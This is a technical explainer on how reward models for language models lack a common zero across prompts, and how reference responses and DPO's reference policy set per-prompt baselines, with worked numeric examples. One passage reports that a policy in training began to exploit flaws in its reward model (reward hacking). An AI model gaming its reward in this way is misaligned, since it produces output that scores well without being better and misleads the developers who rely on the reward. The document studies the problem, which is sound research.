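# Reference response and reference policy: two baselines for language-model rewards, and what each makes comparable across prompts

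## Why do rewards learned from comparisons have no common zero across prompts?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a user's prompt x and a language model's response y and returns a single number r(x,y), the reward. A higher reward is supposed to mean a better response. Developers use rewards to pick the best of several responses, to filter training data, and to train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes responses with high rewards more likely. Researchers call the language model a policy and write it as π(y|x), the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y.

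Most reward models are trained only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If such a model gives a poem a reward of 3 and a piece of code a reward of 2, in response to different prompts, nothing in the training data supports the conclusion that the poem is better.

In the usual procedure, a language model writes two responses to one prompt, a human labeler marks the better one, and developers repeat this over many prompts. Collecting comparisons makes sense because a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is better (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

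### From comparisons to numbers

The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which is much older than language models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths", and to its later formal statement by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength, and the chance of winning a match is the competitor's own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Taking logarithms of the strengths turns this into a rule about differences. For language models the competitors are responses, and the logarithm of the strength is the reward:

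P(y1 preferred to y2, given x) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose two responses have rewards 2.5 and 1.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the first response 73 percent of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 0 gives 50. Rewards of 101 and 100 also give 73 percent, and so do −4 and −5.

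Training fits the network to the recorded choices. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower, and training makes a larger correction in the second case.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the model's assumptions: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator sees that value through a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. Real preferences can break these assumptions, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Rewards would still lack a common zero if the logistic distribution were replaced with a Gaussian one, which gives the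 older Thurstone model, because the preference probability would still depend only on the difference between two scores.

### One free constant for every prompt

Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to every reward for that prompt. Then

(r(x,y1) + c(x)) − (r(x,y2) + c(x)) = r(x,y1) − r(x,y2).

Adding an offset c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x leaves the gaps between those rewards unchanged, so the predicted preferences and the training loss don't change either. The offset can be 0 for one prompt, 40 for another and −7 for a third, and the reward model will fit the comparisons equally well. Collecting more of the same data does not help, because the ambiguity does not depend on sample size, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

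Sports ratings have a milder form of this problem. Adding 100 points to every tennis player's rating changes no match prediction, but there is only one unknown constant, and setting one player's rating to zero fixes it. According to Fang and colleagues, a single constraint like this is enough if the competitors are connected, meaning that a chain of matches links any two of them.

With same-prompt comparisons, each dot in the drawing is now a response to a particular prompt, and no line joins responses to different prompts. The drawing therefore has at least one island per prompt, each with its own free constant, so a dataset with 10,000 prompts leaves at least 10,000 constants open. Similarly, if tennis clubs rated their own members but never played one another, the ratings could be used to compare players within a club but not across clubs.

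Other kinds of data could give rewards a common zero across prompts. Sun and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which the theory allows but common practice does not include. They argue that such labels could be more reliable, because two responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and large differences are easier to judge. Absolute ratings also work. If raters score each response from 0 to 4 and the network learns to predict the scores, adding 40 to every prediction for one prompt makes those predictions badly wrong, and the loss penalizes the error.

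Knowing how strongly a rater prefers one response does not by itself give rewards a common zero across prompts. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers this strength from signals such as the rater's response time, since people tend to decide faster when the difference is plain, and trains a reward model to give stronger preferences larger gaps. Preference strength adds information that a bare choice lacks, but that information is only about gaps, so c(x) still cancels if both responses in every comparison answer the same prompt.

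A trained reward model still returns a definite number for every response, because the network itself sets the zero. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, tested how predictable the resulting rewards are. They took 4,000 prompts covering chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, had five language models write 32 responses to each, and averaged the rewards for each pair of prompt and model. They then tried to predict these averages with a simple linear model that used only a numerical representation of the prompt's text.

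Nothing guaranteed that this would work, because the average contains the arbitrary offset. But for one of the three reward models Hasanaliyev and colleagues studied, the predictions explained between 46 and 59 percent of the variation on prompts held out from the fitting. They speculate that one scale for all prompts may be easiest for a network to learn when it is trained on many prompts and only a few responses to each. So the offsets in a real reward model are not random noise, and they may well carry useful information about quality, but the comparisons don't guarantee that they do.

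### Which choices the offset can change

Whether the lack of a common zero matters depends on how the rewards are used. Suppose one prompt asks for a haiku, another asks for a sorting function, and each has two responses. The table gives the responses' rewards under two reward models that differ only by an offset of 2 on the sorting prompt.

| Response | Reward, model A | Reward, model B |
|---|---|---|
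| Haiku 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Haiku 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sorting function 1 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Sorting function 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Both models rate haiku 1 as the best haiku and function 1 as the best sorting function. They also both predict an 82 percent preference for haiku 1 over haiku 2 and a 60 percent preference for function 1 over function 2. The two models can't be distinguished by comparing answers to the same prompt.

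Suppose a developer wants to keep the best two of the four responses as training data. Using model A's rewards, the developer keeps one haiku and one function, but using model B's, the developer keeps both functions and discards the haiku that everyone liked. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) state the general rule in *Poolwise* that an offset doesn't change pairwise accuracy or the best-of-n choice for a prompt (the highest-scoring of n responses), but can change which responses survive when a developer ranks answers to many prompts in one list. Common benchmarks for reward models, such as RewardBench, would give models A and B identical scores because they check only whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt in the order that people prefer.

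### The offset also drops out of the optimal policy

The offset does not change which policy is optimal in reinforcement learning, even though training averages rewards over many prompts.

RLHF does not simply maximize reward. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it was trained on, and a policy free to go anywhere will drift toward odd responses that happen to score well. Developers therefore start from a fixed model, the reference policy π_ref, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. For each prompt, the objective to maximize is

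(average of r(x,y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

and the full objective averages this over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π; it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favors responses that π_ref makes rare. The positive number β sets the price of departure.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

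π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

Here π∗ is the best policy under the objective, and the sum in Z(x) runs over all possible responses y. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot increase the objective, so r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) must have the same value for every response to the prompt. Solving for π gives the reference probability times exp(r(x,y)/β), up to a constant factor. Dividing by Z(x), the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is also the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation because there are astronomically many possible responses.

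Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, rewards 0 and 2, and β = 1. The weights before division are 0.8 · e^0 = 0.8 and 0.2 · e^2 ≈ 1.48, so Z(x) ≈ 2.28 and the new probabilities are about 0.35 and 0.65. The better response is now more likely, but the worse one keeps about a third of the probability because the reference policy gave it a probability of 0.8. With β = 10, the penalty dominates and the probabilities barely change, to about 0.77 and 0.23. As β shrinks toward zero, nearly all the probability goes to the better response. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

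With β back at 1, adding an offset of 3 makes the rewards 3 and 5. Both weights grow by a factor of e^3, about 20, and so does Z(x), which rises to about 45.8. The probabilities are still 0.35 and 0.65. In general, c(x) multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels. The objective shows this more directly, because every response to x has the same c(x) added to its reward. The offset therefore adds the same amount to every policy's score and cannot favor one over another. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent, because they imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy.

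The size of the gaps between rewards does affect the policy. In the toy case, doubling both rewards, to 0 and 4, raises the better response's probability from 65 to 93 percent. Lamparth and colleagues observe that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, so two reward models can agree on the order of every pair and still produce different policies.

### Two things called a reference

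Comparing rewards across prompts therefore requires choosing a zero for each prompt, and there are two common ways to choose it. One subtracts the reward of a particular reference response y0 to the same prompt, so the score of y is r(x,y) − r(x,y0). The other uses a reference policy π_ref, as in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains a policy π on comparisons without a separate reward model, and its implied reward is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

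A reference response is one piece of text, while a reference policy is a probability distribution over every text the model could write. They are easy to confuse because each gives a score relative to a reference, and an offset c(x) changes neither score. The offset cancels when the reference response's reward is subtracted, and it does not affect the optimal policy.

The term "reference policy" has two meanings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtract the average reward of several reference responses, and they call the models and sampling settings that produced those responses the "reference policy". Their policy supplies texts for a reward model to score. In DPO, the reference policy supplies probabilities, and the reward formula contains no reference response.

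## What does subtracting the reward of a reference response do?

The centered reward of a response y is r(x,y) − r(x,y0), the reward model's score for y minus its score for a reference response y0 to the same prompt x. Any offset c(x) that depends only on the prompt is in both scores, so it cancels, as it does in any comparison between responses to the same prompt.

The subtraction works even if c(x) is unknown. In the earlier table of haikus and sorting functions, every sorting function's reward was 2 points higher under model B than under model A. Suppose the developer adds a reference haiku, with a reward of 1.0 under both models, and a reference sorting function, with a reward of 0.2 under model A and therefore 2.2 under model B. After subtraction, the haikus score 1.0 and −0.5 and the functions score 1.0 and 0.6 under both models. Keeping the two highest-scoring of the four responses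 now gives the same pair under either model, which it didn't before.

### The score as log-odds

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y0)) is the probability P that a rater prefers y to y0. Solving for the difference gives

r(x,y) − r(x,y0) = log(P / (1 − P)),

which is the log-odds that y wins. A score of 0 means that raters would split evenly, so the zero of the centered reward means "as good as y0". At a score of −2, y wins only 12 percent of the time. Haiku 1 and function 1, which both score 1.0, have the same predicted chance of beating their own references. They need not be equally good, because one reference may be much harder to beat than the other.

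The centered reward is the log-odds that a response beats the reference, so small differences in win rate near 100 percent become large differences in reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two responses that beat the reference 99 percent and 99.9 percent of the time. Their centered rewards are about 4.6 and 6.9, a gap as large as the one between responses that win 50 percent and 91 percent of their comparisons. Yet if the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. Wang and colleagues also doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart, so they pass the centered reward through log σ, which levels off at high rewards.

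The log-odds reading also assumes that the reward model predicts preferences accurately. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) checked this while training a small language model, by comparing the predicted probability of beating the reference with the win rate judged by another language model. The two agreed well until the policy began to exploit flaws in the reward model. After that point, a centered reward of 3 no longer implies a 95 percent chance of winning.

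### Which response to subtract

One option is an answer that a person wrote, though this can set a lower standard than it sounds. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the original posters 61 percent of the time. On news articles, raters even preferred the first three sentences to the dataset's reference summary. According to a commentary on this work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the Reddit summaries vary in quality, so beating them does not make a model superhuman. This variation also makes a centered reward of zero a stricter standard on some prompts than on others.

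A canned refusal is easier to obtain as a reference. Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as references for harmlessness, so a positive score means the reward model rates a response as less harmful than a refusal. They did not use refusals as references for helpfulness, where declining to answer is not good enough. The same refusal still sets a higher standard for some prompts than for others. It is harder to beat when the user asks how to build a bomb than when the user asks for a haiku.

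The reference response can also be sampled from the model before it is trained. With one sample per prompt, a reward of zero after subtraction means that the new response scored the same as that one sample. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) samples up to five responses per prompt from the starting model and subtracts their mean reward. The offset c(x) still cancels, because adding it to every reward also raises the mean by c(x).

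Subtracting the mean reward of several references gives the average of the log-odds against each one. Converting that average to a probability can give a very different figure from the chance of beating a reference drawn at random. Suppose y has a reward of 1 and four references have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 8. The mean is 2, so the centered reward is −1, which σ converts to a 27 percent chance of winning. But y beats each of the three weak references 73 percent of the time and almost never beats the strong one, so it wins about 55 percent of the time against a reference drawn at random. Fu and colleagues, who use ten references per prompt by default, compute this average chance of winning by applying σ to each difference and then averaging. Neither score depends on the offset, and both keep the order of the responses to a prompt.

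Using a high quantile of the rewards as the reference makes it harder for a response to score above zero. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sample 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and aim for the 85th percentile of their rewards, so a response scores above zero only if it beats about 85 percent of the model's responses. They want the reference reward to represent a good response that the model can reach, in a range where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful, but no actual text needs to have this reward.

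In practice they predict the quantile from the prompt. One model predicts the mean of the rewards, another predicts the standard deviation, and the reference is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation (about 0.7 for the 75th percentile, if the rewards are normally distributed). A predicted quantile cancels only as much of the offset c(x) as the predictor has learned, whereas a quantile measured on the samples shifts with c(x) and cancels it exactly. The linear predictors of Hasanaliyev and colleagues explained roughly half of the variation in average rewards for one reward model, and a predictor of that quality could leave much of the offset in place.

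### Changing the reference moves whole prompts

Replacing the reference y0 with another response y1 changes every score for the prompt by the same amount:

r(x,y) − r(x,y1) = (r(x,y) − r(x,y0)) + (r(x,y0) − r(x,y1)).

The last bracket does not contain y, so it doesn't change the order of the responses to x or the gaps between them. It depends on x, so scores shift by different amounts for different prompts. The table shows the scores of haiku 1 (reward 2.0) and sorting function 1 (reward 1.2) against four invented references.

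| Reference | Its reward, haiku prompt | Its reward, sorting prompt | Haiku 1, centered | Function 1, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answer | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Canned refusal | −3.0 | −1.5 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Mean of samples | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 85th quantile of samples | 2.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The haiku ranks above the function under the first two references and ties with it under the third. It falls below the function under the fourth because the starting model's haikus vary more in reward than its sorting functions do, so their 85th percentile is further above their mean. Haiku 2 stays 1.5 points below haiku 1 under every reference.

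So centering still leaves a constant to choose for every prompt, but now a developer chooses it and can describe it, whereas the network set the original one by accident. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the quality of the responses selected across prompts depended on which model had written the references. Their references also differed in style from the responses under test. The median lengths were 145 and 169 words for the two models that wrote references, and 60 for the rated responses. If a reward model favors long answers, references like these put the zero too high, and probably by more on some prompts than on others.

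### Noise in a sampled reference

A developer who wants to know whether y beats one particular text has no noise to worry about. Noise enters when a single sample stands in for what the starting model usually writes. Let m(x) be the average reward of the starting model's responses to x, and let e be the amount by which the sampled reference differs from that average. The centered reward is then

r(x,y) − m(x) − e.

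The noise e shifts the rewards of all responses to x by the same amount, so it can't change their order. But if the sampled reference response is unusually good, the rewards of all responses to x drop relative to rewards on other prompts.

Suppose the error e has a standard deviation of 1 on each of two prompts, and a response to the first is truly 0.5 further above its prompt's average than a response to the second. If the two errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4. If they are also normally distributed, they reverse the order of the two responses about 36 percent of the time. Averaging k independent samples divides the variance of e by k, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many samples. With twelve samples per prompt, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.4 and the chance of a reversal to 11 percent.

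How large the noise is in practice can be worked out from a correction that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried. They moved each prompt's average reference reward slightly toward the average over all prompts, giving the prompt's own average a weight of

B = τ² / (τ² + s²/12),

where τ² is the true variance between prompts, s² is the variance between references for one prompt, and 12 is the number of references. B is the share of the observed variation between prompts that is real. It came out at 0.96 to 0.98, so with twelve references noise made up only 2 to 4 percent of the variation. Putting 1 in place of 12 in the formula gives a weight of roughly 0.67 to 0.80, which means that noise would make up between a fifth and a third of the variation between single references. The correction has a side effect: subtracting only a fraction B of the prompt's average also removes only a fraction B of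 c(x).

All of this assumes that every response to a prompt is compared with the same reference. If each response has its own reference, the noise is no longer shared and can change how the responses rank. For example, if two responses have rewards of 3 and 2, and their references have rewards of 4 and 0, the differences are −1 and 2, so the worse response gets the higher score.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran one experiment in which the references differed. They centered each response's reward on those of one, two or three of the other responses to its prompt and kept the top 30 percent of the whole pool. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average helpfulness of the kept responses was 0.19 to 0.30 points lower with one reference than with raw rewards, and 0.14 to 0.21 points lower with three. Some of the extra loss with one reference may come from wrong orderings within prompts. With three, each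 of the four responses is centered on the other three, which widens the gaps between them by a third but keeps their order. The loss extrapolated to an unlimited number of references was still 0.10 to 0.17 points, so noise explains only part of it.

The evidence from training is mixed on whether one reference response is enough. On helpfulness prompts, Shen and colleagues' model led ordinary RLHF by 2.9 percentage points with one reference and 18.5 with five, and they attribute the weak results with a single reference to noise. On harmlessness prompts, the lead was 15.7 points with one reference and 17.7 with five. Fu and colleagues report that one reference was enough for their method.

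### One constant for a whole dataset

Some early RLHF work also used human answers to set the zero of the reward, but it subtracted the same number b on every prompt, so the per-prompt offsets remained. The new reward is r(x,y) − b, where b is the average reward of the human answers over all prompts. Stiennon and colleagues adjusted their trained reward model this way so that "the reference summaries from our dataset achieve a mean score of 0". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the same step for demonstrations that labelers wrote, and justifies it by noting that the training loss does not change when all rewards shift by the same amount.

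Suppose the human summaries of two posts have rewards of 7 and 1. Their mean is 4, so after the adjustment they score 3 and −3. Subtracting each post's own reference would have given both a score of 0. The first human summary still scores 6 points above the second, and the comparisons give no support for those 6 points. In general, b cancels from the difference between any two scores, including scores for different prompts:

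(r(x,y) − b) − (r(x′,y′) − b) = r(x,y) − r(x′,y′).

Subtracting the constant therefore doesn't change the order of a list of responses to many prompts. The constant is still convenient, because without it a reward model could center its outputs on 50 as easily as on 0.

According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source implementations of RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, subtract the mean reward of a calibration dataset and divide by the standard deviation. The division changes the effective β, and because the standard deviation includes variation in c(x), arbitrary offsets can affect training. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within prompts and unrelated offsets have a standard deviation of 3 between prompts, the overall standard deviation is about 3.2. Dividing by it shrinks a real gap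 of 1 between two responses to about 0.3, whereas the gap would stay at 1 without the offsets.

Using the same reference reward for every prompt causes more trouble when a curved function is then applied to the reward. Wang and colleagues tried log σ(r(x,y)), which amounts to using a reference reward of 0 for every prompt, and it trained worse models than the raw reward did. They call such a constant "fundamentally not meaningful". If a prompt has a large positive offset, even poor responses are on the flat part of the curve, where improving them barely increases the transformed reward. With a large negative offset, all responses are on the straight part and the curve has no effect.

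### A penalty during training

Offsets can also be removed while the reward model is still learning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add a penalty to the usual loss for each compared pair:

η · (r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l))²,

where η is a small positive number and y_w and y_l are again the chosen and rejected responses. Rewards of 6 and 4 add up to 10 and incur a penalty of 100η. Rewards of 1 and −1 have the same gap, so they fit the rater's choice equally well, and they incur no penalty. The penalty therefore pulls the mean of each pair toward zero. Unlike the constant b, it acts on every prompt separately.

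Eisenstein and colleagues needed this because they were combining several reward models. Suppose three models give two responses rewards of (5, 4), (0, 1) and (11, 10). Two of the three prefer the first response. But the second model has the lowest offset, so it always gives the lowest reward, and a developer who takes the minimum of the three rewards picks the second response. The median always comes from the first model. Shifting each pair to have mean zero gives (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The two responses then have the same minimum, which reflects the disagreement, and the median follows the majority.

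The penalty in effect uses the compared responses as the reference, and scoring a new response doesn't require a second run of the reward model. A new prompt has no pair to average, so its zero point depends on how well the network generalizes from its training prompts. The zero point also depends on which responses the raters saw. For example, one prompt's two training responses might both be excellent and another's both dreadful, with the same gap in each pair. The penalty pulls both means toward zero, so the better dreadful response gets about the same reward as the better excellent one.

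## What does DPO's implicit reward measure?

DPO's implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is zero when the trained policy and the reference policy are equally likely to write the response. *KTO* (2024) describes the log-ratio as the drop in the response's surprisal (its negative log-probability) from the reference policy to the trained one. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, an implicit reward of 1 means training made the response e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely.

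Such a ratio can be treated as a reward because the formula for the optimal policy can be solved for the reward.

### From the optimal policy back to the reward

The best policy for a reward r is π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

In the earlier two-response example (reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, rewards 0 and 2, β = 1), the optimal probabilities were 0.35 and 0.65. The log-ratios are therefore −0.82 and 1.18, and log Z(x) is 0.82. Adding 0.82 to each log-ratio gives back the rewards 0 and 2.

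The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to x, so it cancels from the reward gap between two of them:

r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) = β log(π∗(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π∗(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x)).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this gap. Rafailov and colleagues put the right-hand side into the usual reward-model loss, with the policy they are training in place of π∗, and get the DPO loss:

−log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

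Training usually starts with π equal to π_ref, where every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update is proportional to the probability that the current implicit rewards assign to the wrong choice. This probability is 0.05 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and 0.95 when it is 3 lower.

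The cancellation needs two responses to one prompt. With a single response there is nothing to subtract, and β log Z(x) stays in the formula. With responses to different prompts x and x′, the gap between their rewards is the gap between their implicit rewards plus

β log Z(x) − β log Z(x′).

*GIFT* (2025) gives the unknown Z(x) as the reason that DPO trains on pairs and cannot use a label attached to a single response.

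Leaving out π_ref, unlike leaving out Z(x), changes the gaps between scores within a prompt, because π_ref depends on the response. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of how reward models hold up under realistic changes to their inputs, sets π_ref to 1 when a model's reference policy is unavailable, so the score becomes β log π(y|x). In the example, the two scores would be −1.05 and −0.43, a gap of 0.61 instead of the true 2. The order stays the same here, but other numbers could reverse it.

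### The zero is the soft value

The quantity β log Z(x) is called the soft value, V(x), because it is the best result that any policy can reach on the prompt. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, states the identity behind this. For every policy π, the average reward minus the penalty equals

V(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π∗).

No policy can therefore score above V(x), and only π∗ reaches it.

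For the example prompt, the reference policy has an average reward of 0.4 and no penalty, for a total of 0.4. A policy that always writes the better response has a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1/0.2), about 1.61, so its total is 0.39, slightly worse than no training. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.30 and a penalty of 0.47, for a total of 0.82, which is the soft value.

DPO's implicit reward omits β log Z(x), so at the optimum it equals r(x,y) − V(x). A response scores zero if its reward equals V(x), the highest value of expected reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve on that prompt.

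This zero depends on β. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that a soft value lies between the average reward of the reference policy's responses and the highest reward among them. It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks. For the example:

| β | Soft value | Implicit reward, worse response | Implicit reward, better response |
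|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | −0.43 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.82 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 1.84 | −1.84 | 0.16 |

The gap between the two rewards is 2 in every row. With a large β, the implicit rewards are close to −0.4 and 1.6, the values given by subtracting the mean reward of many reference samples. With a small β, even the best response that the reference policy could produce scores barely above zero.

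### A definite score without the prompt's level

In the example, adding the offset of 3 to the rewards raises the soft value from 0.82 to 3.82 but leaves the optimal policy and the implicit rewards of −0.82 and 1.18 unchanged. In general, adding c(x) to the reward raises r(x,y) and V(x) equally, so the implicit reward of the optimal policy does not change.

Rafailov and colleagues build this into a theorem about classes of equivalent rewards, which differ only by a function of the prompt. Theorem 1 of their paper concerns the case where β is positive and the reference policy gives every response some probability. Every class then contains a reward of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π. To find it, start from any reward in the class and subtract its soft value:

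f(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x) · exp(r(x,y′)/β).

The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so f(r) belongs to the same class as r. f(r) also equals β times the log-ratio of r's optimal policy, by the inverted formula. Rafailov and colleagues call f a projection. Applying it a second time changes nothing, because the soft value of f(r) is zero.

Each class contains only one log-ratio reward. Suppose two policies π and π′ give log-ratio rewards that differ by c(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(c(x)/β) for every response y. The probabilities under each policy sum to 1, so exp(c(x)/β) must be 1 and c(x) must be 0.

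The condition that picks out this reward is

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) = 1.

The average of exp(implicit reward/β) over the reference policy's responses is 1. In the example, the average is 0.8 · 0.44 + 0.2 · 3.24, which is 0.35 + 0.65, or 1. These two terms are the trained policy's probabilities, which always sum to 1, so the condition holds however well or badly the policy was trained.

The log-ratio that defines DPO's implicit reward has no free constant, so anyone with the two policies will compute the same number. Some descriptions of DPO make the implicit reward sound less definite. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls it "identified up to the prompt-dependent constant" β log Z(x), and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes it as the log-ratio plus a free offset for each prompt. Both are right about the reward r that a policy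 is optimal for, since many rewards lead to the same policy.

The log-ratio does not include the prompt's overall reward level. A second prompt with the same reference probabilities but rewards of 10 and 12 has the same optimal policy and implicit rewards as the prompt with rewards of 0 and 2, although its soft value is 10 higher, at 10.82. The extra 10 may mean nothing if the rewards came from comparisons, but if they came from absolute ratings, it could be a real difference in quality that the log-ratio leaves out.

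The theorem lets π be any probability distribution, but no real network can represent all of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) works through an example with one prompt, three possible responses and a policy with one adjustable parameter. Near the starting point, the policy can raise the first response's implicit reward only by lowering the second's, while the third's stays at zero. The policy therefore cannot represent most sets of rewards, and DPO's outcome depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data. For some counts, DPO reverses a preference and lowers the expected reward. Even a policy that can represent the optimum may not reach it from limited data, because the DPO loss contains too little information to calibrate the probabilities, as Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*.

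### What the implicit reward averages to

Averaged over the trained policy's own responses, the implicit reward is

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

directly from the definition of the KL divergence. This is never negative. In the example it is 0.47. A policy therefore gives its own responses a positive average score on every prompt where training changed it, including prompts where its responses are poor. The average shows how far the policy moved, weighted by β.

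KTO uses this average as a reference point. It trains on single responses that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, so a term that depends only on the prompt cannot cancel between two responses. Instead, KTO subtracts KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the log-ratio, which moves the zero to the policy's own average. Sampling from the policy during training is slow, so KTO estimates one value for each small batch by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts, and replaces negative estimates with zero. Because all prompts in the batch share that value, it cannot supply each prompt's missing level, just as the single constant b in early RLHF could not remove the offsets.

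Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the implicit reward is

−β · KL(π_ref ‖ π),

which is never positive. It is −0.42 in the example. The two divergences differ because KL is not symmetric. Together they place the soft value between two averages of the ordinary reward: V(x) is 0.42 above what the reference policy earns and 0.47 below what the optimal policy earns.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the second average to explain why the probability of the chosen responses often falls during DPO training. Developers commonly make the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on those same chosen responses. The chosen responses then resemble samples from π_ref, so their average implicit reward starts at zero and has to fall as the policy moves away from π_ref.

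They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries to check this. With the initial fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both fell, while the gap between them widened. Without it, the implicit rewards of chosen summaries stayed above zero. A negative implicit reward means only that the trained policy is less likely than the reference policy to write a response, so it doesn't show that people disliked it.

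### A good answer can score near zero

No probability exceeds 1, so no implicit reward can exceed

β log(1/π_ref(y|x)).

If β is 1, a response that the reference policy gives with probability 0.9 can score at most 0.105, while one with probability 0.01 can score up to 4.6. There is no lower limit, because training can push a response's probability arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose a prompt has one good answer, with reference probability 0.9, and one bad answer, with probability 0.1. If the good answer's reward is 2 higher, the implicit rewards are 0.09 and −1.91. If it is 10 higher, they are 0.105 and −9.89. The gap is correct in both cases, but almost all of the change is in the bad answer's score, so you could hardly tell from the good answer's score alone that its lead had grown fivefold.

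This limit is loose for a single long response. A 200-token response whose tokens (words or pieces of words) each have a reference probability of 0.5 can score up to 13.9 even with β at 0.1. But the same argument gives a tighter limit on the average reward over a group of responses. If the reference policy solves a problem 90 percent of the time, in thousands of different wordings, the trained policy can at most raise the total probability of those solutions from 0.9 to 1. One wording may become much more likely, but the implicit reward averaged over the reference policy's correct solutions is at most 0.105β.

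Mathematics problems make this easy to see, because their rewards do have a common zero. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, give a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. If the reference policy is correct with probability p, the soft value is

V(x) = β log(1 − p + p · exp(1/β)).

With β = 0.5, the value they use when estimating V(x), an easy and a hard problem compare as follows:

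| Problem | p | Soft value | Implicit reward if correct | Implicit reward if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

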